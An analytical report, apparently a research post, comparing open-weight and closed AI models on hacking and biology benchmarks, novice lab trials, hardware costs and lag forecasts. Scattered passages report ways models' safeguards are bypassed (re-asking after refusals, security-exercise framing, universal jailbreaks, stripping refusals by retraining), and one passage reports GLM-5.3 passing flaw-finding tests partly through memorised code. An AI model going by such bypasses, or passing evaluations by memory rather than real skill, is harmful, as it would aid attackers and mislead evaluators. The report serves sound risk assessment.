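*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes the tests Anthropic then ran itself. GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on ExploitBench in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference too small to separate the models. In July, neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 had ever taken full control, so open models seem to have gone from never succeeding to nearly matching Mythos Preview within weeks. Anthropic sells closed models and has argued that open ones are dangerous, which gives it a reason to stress GLM-5.3's strength. But the result also makes its own restricted model look less exceptional.

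Mythos Preview was no longer the frontier by then. It succeeded in only 14% of Anthropic's attempts, while the leading models in the joint AISI and CAISI test had taken full control in about half of the cases, though some of that difference may come from the set-up. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol (Goryachev, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra Scored 100% on an AI Cybersecurity Benchmark*). ExploitBench can therefore no longer measure progress by closed models, and the gap in scores between open and closed models will become as uninformative as the one on MMLU.

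GLM-5.3 was further behind on long attacks. The security company Irregular tests models on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks in which each stage depends on earlier ones. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025, and closed models began to solve scenarios in early 2026. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open model to do so, roughly half a year later.

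GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns*, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* mentions another closed-model result of 12 out of 12. Irregular used different sets of scenarios, so these numbers don't give an exact gap, but the sets would have to differ greatly in difficulty to explain such different results.

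Some of GLM-5.3's successes at finding flaws also depended on memory. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. Code remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In some of those runs, the remembered code gave the model an early clue, and in others it only supported what the model had already found. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so this is more a reason to distrust such tests in general than evidence that GLM-5.3 is further behind.

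Estimates of GLM-5.3's overall lag differ. Reuters reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, put it at around four months. In October, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months, based on its Cyber ECI. This index combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them about building working attacks, much as the general ECI combines benchmarks from many fields.

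The two estimates may be closer than they look. If Epoch AI counted back from late August, when GLM-5.3's weights came out, the model matched the frontier of about February, before Mythos Preview. If Epoch AI counted back from mid-October, when it published the estimate, GLM-5.3 matched the frontier of March or April, about five months before its release. Mythos Preview was also about seven months ahead of the trend on the Cyber ECI, so a small difference in GLM-5.3's score could put it just before or just after that jump and change its lag by two months or more.

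Later in October, Epoch AI reported a test on current software, the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before most users receive the update, and in the meantime the fix can reveal the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim.

The Firefox result shows that an open model can already do this task, but it doesn't measure how far ahead the best closed models are. The task is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the model can use the published fix to work out where the flaw is. GLM-5.3 has also found unknown flaws while working with human researchers at Anthropic. In one session, it found several in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. Because the researchers guided it, the session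 is weaker evidence of what the model can do alone.

### The same models on GPQA Diamond

CAISI gave GLM-5.2 and three closed models science questions and hacking tests. CTF-Archive, the second hacking test in the table, has 285 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver must get past a program's security to find a hidden piece of text.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
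| GLM-5.2 (open) | 91.4% | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.9% | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.5% | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 92.9% | 57.2% | 65.6% |

GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score is little more than half that of Opus 4.8, although on GPQA Diamond it looks as good as Opus 4.8 and close to GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview also scores far higher than GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, despite scoring lower on GPQA Diamond.

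Part of the contrast again comes from the scoring scale, so the next table shows each closed model's odds of success divided by GLM-5.2's. The ratios for ExploitBench are rough because its score is a share of markers.

| Closed model | GPQA Diamond | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Mythos Preview | 1.2 | 4.9 | 2.9 |

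All three closed models have a larger lead on both hacking tests than on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, even when scores are converted to odds. In odds, GPT-5.5's lead is only slightly larger on ExploitBench than on GPQA Diamond, so the scoring scale explains most of the contrast between those two tests. It explains little of the contrast for Mythos Preview.

The contrast between knowledge and cyber tests is sharpest for Kimi K3. On the knowledge test GPQA Diamond, GPT-5.6 Sol's odds of answering a question correctly were 1.1 times K3's, according to Moonshot AI's figures. On the cyber test ExploitBench, the leading American models' average score corresponds to odds 6.7 times K3's.

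K3 did well on Irregular's short technical tasks, and Irregular concludes that its disadvantage lies less in basic security knowledge than in keeping a long operation coherent and recovering from setbacks. So although GPQA Diamond contains no questions about computing, a multiple-choice exam on cyber security might show near-parity too.

GLM-5.3 is further evidence that hacking skill can improve without much new knowledge. It more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on tests of building attacks. According to its model card, the two models share the same base model, and all the gains came from later training. Later training can add some facts, but most of what a model knows comes from the text used to train the base model.

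### How the test conditions affect the gap

CAISI and AISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, such as the filters that block hacking requests, to measure the models' full ability. The gap in what people can use is smaller, because those without special access can't switch off these safeguards. For them, an open model may even be more useful for an attack. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, but it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks.

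AISI also did little to adapt the open models to its tests, so it thinks its results slightly underestimate them. A skilled user might get better results from the same weights. Z.ai's success with GLM-5.3 suggests that further training can improve a model much more than better prompting can, but few attackers have the resources of an AI company.

Token limits strongly affect how capable a model looks. Lyptus Research estimated that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete tasks that take a person 3.1 hours with two million tokens, and 10.5 hours with ten million, according to The Decoder. Comparisons between models seem less sensitive to the limit. AISI repeated its narrow tests with all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, and each open model still matched the same closed models. The results on simulated networks are less certain, because AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it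 reached the limit of 100 million tokens. If GLM-5.2 had permanently stopped improving by then, a higher limit would widen the gap.

The most important difference from real attacks is that The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive software, and its builders deliberately left a path through it. The joint assessment therefore says only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks that someone has already given it access to.

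AISI's newer network, Zero Energy, is harder because its machines have automated protection and it has no deliberately planted attack path. GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in all 12 completed attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. Nobody was watching this network either, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains.

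All three of those models are closed, so the results don't show how far behind open models are on Zero Energy. AISI says open models may reach comparable cyber capabilities in 2027. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so that would mean a lag of 4 to 16 months.

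## Do knowledge scores show dangerous capability in biology?

The best open models score at least about twice as high as human experts on written tests of practical biology, and close to GPT-5.5. It is much less clear whether the models make anyone more dangerous. In the largest published laboratory trial, novices with access to closed models completed a sequence of virus-production tasks no more often than novices with only the internet, but the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect.

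A knowledge test might come closer to measuring danger in biology than in any other field. Few people are trained to work with dangerous viruses, and this shortage of expertise is one of the barriers to making a biological weapon. A model that answers questions as well as a virologist could lower that barrier.

The other barriers include materials, equipment, intent and hands-on skill. Much of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and find hard to put into words, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the gap between AI's abilities on a computer and physical laboratory work as a significant constraint.

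A model can increase risk even if it can't lower every barrier. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone has a 20% chance of writing a workable plan and, because of poor laboratory skills, a 5% chance of carrying it out. The overall chance is 1%. A model that raises the first figure to 60% triples the overall chance to 3%. But the model adds nothing if the person could have found an equally good plan online. Researchers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than with the tools they would otherwise use.

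### WMDP and its shortcuts

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, is a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cyber security. It has 4,157 questions, which experts wrote at a total cost of more than $200,000 (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024). Because a public test of weapons knowledge would teach readers that knowledge, the questions cover only precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous information, and the developers removed sensitive and export-controlled material. One biology question asks which viral vector, a modified virus that carries genes into cells, works on both dividing and non-dividing cells.

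*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, where random guessing would give 25%. Under the usual correction for guessing, 46% would count as knowing 28% of the answers. A small model the researchers trained scored 50%, four points higher than always picking the longest answer. A score near 50% is therefore a poor measure of how much biology a model knows.

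They made two stricter versions of the biology test. The first dropped every question that three other models could guess from the options alone, which left 868. The second had 1,076 questions and never showed the model a list of options. Instead, a program measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, adjusted for length, so the model couldn't compare the answers.

The researchers needed these versions to judge a safeguard: training models from scratch on text after filtering out documents about dangerous biology. They compared this with a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of such topics. The ranking of the two safeguards depended on the test format. Scrambling lowered scores slightly more on the stricter multiple-choice test, but filtering worked slightly better when the test gave no list of options, and the filtered models then did no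 better than chance.

Two other results suggest that models can gain points through exam technique rather than knowledge. In one experiment, the researchers manipulated the filtered models' internal activity to draw out hidden knowledge. This worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed on questions without answer options, and the researchers suspect that the models had learned general tricks for multiple choice. In another experiment, they trained filtered models on documents containing deliberately false biology, and the models' scores often rose. False documents shouldn't teach correct facts, so the researchers think the biological vocabulary may have helped the models exploit clues in the questions.

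WMDP scores are therefore weak evidence about how much hazardous knowledge open and closed models share. A model can also use a fact it hasn't memorised. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, as a web search might. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could run the same search without the model, so the model would probably offer little uplift.

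The AI company Reflection ran WMDP's chemistry questions on 13 open models, including its own, Beam, for the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The models scored from 58.6% to 78.2%. For biology, Reflection used newer tests on which guessing helps much less.

### Open and closed models on laboratory questions

The best known of these is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Its questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories, such as why an experiment failed. SecureBio says they focus on methods that could be used for harmful or legitimate purposes, but leave out overtly hazardous material. The version SecureBio used in April 2026 had 322 questions, some with images. A July version has 279, of which 107 need only text.

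Each question in the July version lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. Guessing by coin toss on each statement would give the right answer one time in 16 with four statements and about one time in 1,000 with ten. Picking the longest option is also unlikely to earn a model a high score. Human experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions.

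SecureBio has three related tests. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory methods, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work with pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse. World-Class Biology has 96 written-answer questions that only a handful of specialists could answer.

Reflection tested the 13 open models on all four, and SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with its external biology filter switched off.

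| Test | Human experts | Best open model | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 21.1% (text only) | GLM-5.2, 56.4% (text only) | 52.0% (with images) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Typically below 33% | Kimi K3, 59.3% | 56.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Typically below 31% | Beam, 61.0% | 64.7% |
| World-Class Biology | Typically below 14% | Kimi K3, 47.9% | 53.2% |

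The virology scores of GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 aren't comparable, because the open model didn't have to interpret images. In the other rows, neither side has a clear lead. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has only 100 questions, so the standard error of a score near 60% is about five points, which is more than the gap between the two models. The two organisations also used different settings, and perhaps different versions of some tests. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.5, so the gap to the current frontier may be wider.

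Even weak open models do well on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. All 13 scored at least 48.3%, well above the typical expert, including gpt-oss-120b, which recalled few facts on AA-Omniscience. On the virology test, Kimi K3 scored 50.5%, the same as its predecessor Kimi K2.6, although K3 answered far more questions correctly on AA-Omniscience. The virology test may depend less on isolated facts than AA-Omniscience does, or its 107 questions may be too few to show K3's advantage.

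Refusals complicate comparisons with closed models. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the pathogen questions, and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. The raw scores count refusals as wrong answers. SecureBio separately reports scores for only the questions a model answered, but those questions may be easier than the rest. For the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio also tested a "railfree", or "helpful-only", version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

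Some tests require models to do more than answer questions. In one, a model uses software to design DNA fragments that should fit together into a longer sequence. Three open models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, passed every attempt. The test has only ten target sequences. A program checks the designs, so the test doesn't show whether they would work in a laboratory.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many months open models trail closed ones in biology. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 compares the models' abilities in cyber security, software, science and mathematics. Its dedicated biology test measures whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are right. The four-to-eight-month lag in the UK AI Security Institute's trends report comes from general benchmarks. The best place to look for a biology-specific lag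 is the public dashboard where SecureBio combines its tests into a Bio Capabilities Index, using the same method as Epoch AI's general index.

The individual tests give only a rough idea of the lag. Kimi K3 scored above GPT-5.5 on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test about three months after GPT-5.5 came out, which suggests a lag of three months or less. On World-Class Biology, K3 scored about eight points lower than GPT-5.2, which was seven months old when K3 launched. That comparison uses GPT-5.2's score on the questions it didn't refuse, and with 96 questions the gap could be due to chance. But the gap fits the wider pattern that open models are weaker when they have to write answers that depend on rare knowledge. NTI expects a shortage of data to widen the divide between open and proprietary models in biology.

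### The trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help people do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous topics.

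The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and had to work out which materials to use. The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind researchers use to carry genes into cells. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results.

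| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The groups differed by one person on the main outcome. The 95% interval runs from about a quarter as many completions with models as without them to 2.6 times as many, so the result is compatible with models hurting performance, making no difference or helping quite a lot.

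The group with models showed some signs of a benefit. It succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis they hadn't planned, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that access to models makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive.

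The trial had less statistical power than planned because the work was so hard. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core sequence. At the lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

The participants' behaviour suggests why high test scores translated into so little laboratory success. Experts write test questions in technical terms, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. The models often recommended incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and participants with models requested the right materials no more often than those without. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with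 models came to think the models less helpful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

Some participants may not have used the models as well as they could have. Four in ten never uploaded a picture, even though the models could analyse images. But people who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, so more use alone doesn't seem to improve results.

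The trial used only closed models, but its result is still relevant to open ones. Most of the models had come out by June 2025, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks of the trial. By January 2026, the open model Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than o3, one of the models in the trial. If open models are as good at biology as their general scores suggest, those from early 2026 would have helped novices about as much as most of the models in the trial did, and later ones may help more.

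### Writing a plan

Models seem to help more with planning than with laboratory work. The UK AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with frontier models as for those with only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). The groups' success rates differed by a smaller factor. For example, if 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, 54% of the group with models would have done so.

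The Institute also says that novices have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no figures for this, and people who persist with an experiment may also ask the model more questions. Hong and colleagues looked for the same relationship and didn't find it.

Reflection ran a small trial with two open models, Beam and Kimi K3. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus, on paper only. Ten people used each model, and nobody could use other sources. A specialist marked the plans against a checklist.

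Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. The average score was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one person's score of 56 made up most of the Kimi K3 group's total. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial doesn't support such a strong conclusion because it had no comparison group working without a model. The groups were also tiny. Two of the ten Kimi K3 users made some progress, so the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

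The Institute's participants may have done better because they could also use the internet, or because the task or the marking was easier. Both studies tested writing, the part of the work where a language model should help most.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Ordinary tests of an open model can understate the danger, because anyone who has the weights can train it further. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how capable an attacker could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls the method malicious fine-tuning. For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating threats and used reinforcement learning to make the model as good at them as possible, while letting it browse the web.

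The resulting model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below "High", a level in its safety policy that calls for stronger safeguards. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what was possible in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that on most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level.

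This study comes closer to measuring danger than a standard knowledge test does, because it accounts for what a determined, well-equipped attacker might do. OpenAI also used its own training methods, which few attackers could match. But the study measured the model's performance on tests rather than how much the model helped people, and OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss-120b stayed below its "High" capability threshold even after malicious training, yet in Reflection's tests the ordinary version beat the typical expert on questions about dangerous pathogens. If OpenAI's judgement is right, an above-expert score on such a test isn't enough to show that a model is highly dangerous.

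However, the reassurance applies to gpt-oss, not to the open models that followed. OpenAI argued partly that gpt-oss remained weaker than o3, and at least one open model has since scored higher than o3 on a general index.

### Has the danger spread with the knowledge?

Those who think dangerous capability in biology has spread can point out that anyone who can run an open model, with its refusals removed if necessary, can now get expert-level answers about laboratory virology. If those answers are good enough for the task, it hardly matters how far open models trail closed ones. The Institute's protocol study also shows that non-experts can get some of this knowledge in a usable form.

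Closed developers have taken the possibility seriously. O'Brien and colleagues recount that in 2025 Anthropic said it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or make such weapons, and turned on stronger protections as a precaution. Anthropic was expressing uncertainty rather than reporting a measured uplift. Claude Opus 4 was one of the models available to the novices in the laboratory trial.

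The opposing view is that the tests leave out the scarce skills the work requires. The experts' low scores support this. Virologists who answer about a fifth of the virology questions correctly can work in a laboratory, while most novices couldn't complete the core sequence even with access to models that outscore those virologists. The strict marking understates the experts' knowledge, but the test evidently misses much of what makes them competent.

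The laboratory trial provides direct evidence for this view, but it is not conclusive. Hong and colleagues caution against using it to estimate the worst case. Its interval includes an uplift of more than twofold, and doubling even a very small risk could matter if the consequences were catastrophic. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. This made the trial easier than a real attempt, so its success rates are weak evidence of how often such an attempt would work.

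Models may pose more risk when trained biologists use them than when novices do. Trained biologists already have the hands-on skill, can spot a model's mistakes and know what to ask. Hong and colleagues suggest that this may be why AI has sped up the work of trained researchers but did little for the novices in their study. After testing GPT-5.5, SecureBio concluded that the model's safeguards probably limit its usefulness to novices, but that the help it could give experts with sophisticated planning remains a critical concern. The same concern applies, with fewer safeguards, to an open model that knows as much and whose user has removed its refusals.

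I think open models have spread much of the written knowledge that these tests measure, and they probably help novices about as much as closed models with similar scores would without safeguards. The best estimate of that help in the laboratory is small and very uncertain. How much open models help experts is unknown, and a higher score on a knowledge test wouldn't show it.

A larger trial could detect whether using a model doubles people's odds of success. If about 6.6% succeed without a model, the trial would need roughly 315 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, about four times as many per group as Hong and colleagues had in 2025. Measuring the gap between open and closed models would require one group using an open model, one using a closed model and one using neither. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

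## When can anyone use what the frontier could do?

In August 2026 an open model nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted closed model from April, at turning known software flaws into complete attacks. On a broader score for the same skill, open models took until November. If open models trail GPT-6 Astra's release by four to ten months, they would match it between January and July 2027. Even then, few people could run such a model themselves, because the strongest open models need data-centre hardware.

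### From a restricted model to a public download

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, describe Mythos Preview as a step-change over earlier models in building exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws, because it could both produce the pieces of an attack and join them into a complete one. They say this ability was one of Anthropic's main reasons for not releasing the model generally. Anthropic instead offered it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws.

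Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 only temporarily. When it announced the model on 14 August, it gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments, Axios reports. It released the weights on 28 August, according to *GLM-5.3*. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, permanently require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

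Moonshot AI put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service on 23 October and published the weights twelve days later, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Delays of about two weeks add little to a lag of several months. They are useful mainly because the developer can still change or cancel the release of the weights if late testing turns up a problem.

Neither model comes with a standard open-source licence. Moonshot AI lets people use, alter and redistribute K3.1 Pro, but a company that sells it as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement. Such terms restrain businesses but don't stop a criminal who already has the files from using the model.

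Outsiders soon used GLM-5.3 to produce the Firefox attacks described earlier, which Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. The team imitated an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources and gave the model up to 48 hours for each Firefox release. The fastest attack took 12 hours. On the most recent releases, the model had to combine the flaw revealed by the published fix with an unpublished one, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October. Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although the team spent about $100,000 on them.

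### The hardware an open model needs

Kimi K3's published weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware. That is about 4.5 bits per parameter, so they are already compressed. At the usual 16 bits, a model with this many parameters would take up 5.6 terabytes.

Mozilla recommends running K3 on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that data centres use for AI. The developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, recommend at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and several machines for heavy traffic. Mozilla describes K3 as open, but says most people who download it could not run it.

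Smaller models are easier to run but weaker. In Mozilla's September 2026 chart of the Artificial Analysis index, the best open model that fits on one server scored 52.6, about 10 points below the top score. The best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 40, about 23 points below. Both gaps were much larger than the three points between Kimi K3 and the best closed model.

A single processor can still be far beyond a home user's budget. Inkling-Small, an open model from Thinking Machines, fits on one Nvidia B300, a data-centre chip, but needs at least 180 gigabytes of memory, and GLM-5.3 needs at least 217. A top gaming card has 32 gigabytes. At four bits per parameter, that could hold at most 64 billion parameters, with no room left for the text the model is working on. Kimi K3 has about 44 times that many parameters.

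In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card performed as well as frontier models released a year or less earlier. It had not listed a newer estimate by the end of October 2026. If the finding still holds, a home computer could run a model as capable as Mythos Preview by April 2027 and one as capable as GPT-6 Astra by September 2027.

Those dates are less certain than the finding. Epoch AI's estimate concerned general performance and predates the large jumps in cyber capability in 2026. Small models are also weak at recalling facts. An attacker's model might be able to look up missing facts, but a web search can't make up for poor planning over a long attack.

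### What it costs to run one

People without the hardware can rent it or pay a hosting company by the token. AISI used developers' advertised prices to compare the cost of open models with the cost of the closed models they roughly matched on its narrow tasks.

| Job | Closed model | Open model | Ratio of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network | Claude Opus 4.6, $85 | GLM-5.2, $46 | 1.8 |
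| One run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5, $85 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, $1.19 | 71 |
| One narrow task that both models always solve | Claude Opus 4.6, $15.17 | GLM-5.2, $6.12 | 2.5 |
| One narrow task that both models always solve | Claude Opus 4.5, $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, $0.28 | 45 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro's attempts are cheaper, but it got less far than Opus 4.5 on the simulated network, so it would need more of them to succeed. The expected cost of one success is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it works. At these prices, DeepSeek V4 Pro would still cost less per success than Opus 4.5 if it succeeded only a fiftieth as often, as long as failed attempts had no other consequences.

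Preparation can cost far more than the attack. Ament and colleagues spent about $1,000 on computing for each successful Firefox attack, but more than $100,000 on the whole Firefox project, including tests and a realistic offline copy of the target. That is more than $16,000 for each of the six releases. Someone who copied a finished set-up would pay much less.

Prices are also falling. Moonshot AI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, a third less than for K3. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller open model with about 300 billion parameters, costs roughly a tenth as much as GLM-5.3, according to Global Times' *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3-Flash model, powered by 100,000 domestically made chips*.

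The blogger jyn concludes that almost anyone with some savings could run GLM-5.3-Flash day and night, and that attackers can now repeat attacks with hardly any human involvement. The claim about cost is plausible. But the Firefox attacks used the full GLM-5.3, and its failure on Chrome shows that even the larger model can't successfully attack every target.

Costs are falling for closed models too. GPT-6 Astra typically took 42.6 hours and $429 to take over Zero Energy, AISI's hardened test network, according to Help Net Security. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168. If an open model can take over the same network in 2027, computing costs this low won't deter many attackers.

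### Who uses open models

Developers already use open models heavily. Mozilla counted tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects programmers to hundreds of models, and found that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 were open. Seven of those eight were Chinese. Z.ai says its GLM-5.3-Flash processed 62 trillion tokens under another name on OpenRouter and a similar service before the company revealed that it had made the model.

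But closed providers received 96% of the money spent on models through OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to the Linux Foundation. Both figures can be accurate, because they come from different years and open models cost less per token. OpenRouter's customers are unusual because they have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models. Most chatbot users go directly to the chatbot's developer.

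Agent Arena gives some idea of how well these models do in practice. It ranks them on real tasks, using signs such as whether a user confirms that the work is done, complains or has to correct the model. In more than 17,500 sessions, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open models but 13th overall, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Yet on GPQA Diamond, it scored within two points of the best of the twelve closed models ranked above it.

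None of these figures measures how many people use open models to attack others. A criminal who runs a model on private hardware leaves no record with OpenRouter or the developer, so harmful use could spread widely before anyone measured it.

### Safeguards on published weights

A developer can enforce its safeguards only on computers it controls, so anyone who runs published weights elsewhere can leave out the filters and retrain the model not to refuse. Users often don't need to take these steps. AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. Ament and colleagues presented their Firefox attacks as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's own, stopped them.

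The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking tests. But GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, so the wording of a request evidently matters.

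Closed models' safeguards fail too. Another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions on many topics. But the two models' developers can block a jailbreak for every user once they learn of it.

A more durable approach is to leave the dangerous ability out of the weights. Moonshot AI removed cyber-related data from K3.1 Pro's training but kept general programming data. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar unfiltered version, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The filtered version's odds of success were a little less than half those of the unfiltered one.

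That is a real reduction, but K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training, and filtering the new data can't erase what K3 had already learned. Other people can also train the published model on hacking tasks, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, though few have Z.ai's resources. Filtering makes misuse harder but doesn't rule it out.

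### A worked forecast

The simplest way to forecast when an open model will match a closed one is to add a past lag to the closed model's release date. Epoch AI's average lag on its general index is four months, and AISI found the same lag for GLM-5.2 on narrow hacking tasks. The top of AISI's range is seven months for 2026 and ten months for 2025.

| Lag | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
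|---|---|---|
| 4 months | August 2026 | January 2027 |
| 7 months | November 2026 | April 2027 |
| 10 months | February 2027 | July 2027 |

The forecast for Mythos Preview can be checked against the open models published by early December 2026, which include GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo. Mistral released the weights of Large 4 the same week Moonshot AI released those of K3.1 Pro, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. GLM-5.3 and the two Kimi models have scores on the hacking tests that Mythos Preview took.

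| Threshold | Mythos Preview | Open model | Months from April to its weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing The Last Ones at least once in ten attempts | 3 times | Kimi K3, once | About 3 |
| CyberGym score | 83.1% | GLM-5.3, 84.5% | 4 |
| Complete attacks on ExploitBench, counting a near-tie | 56 | GLM-5.3, 50 | 4 |
| ExploitBench score | 57.2% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 74.7% | 7 |
| Average of 22 steps on The Last Ones | 22 | Kimi K3, 17 (not reached) | More than 3 |

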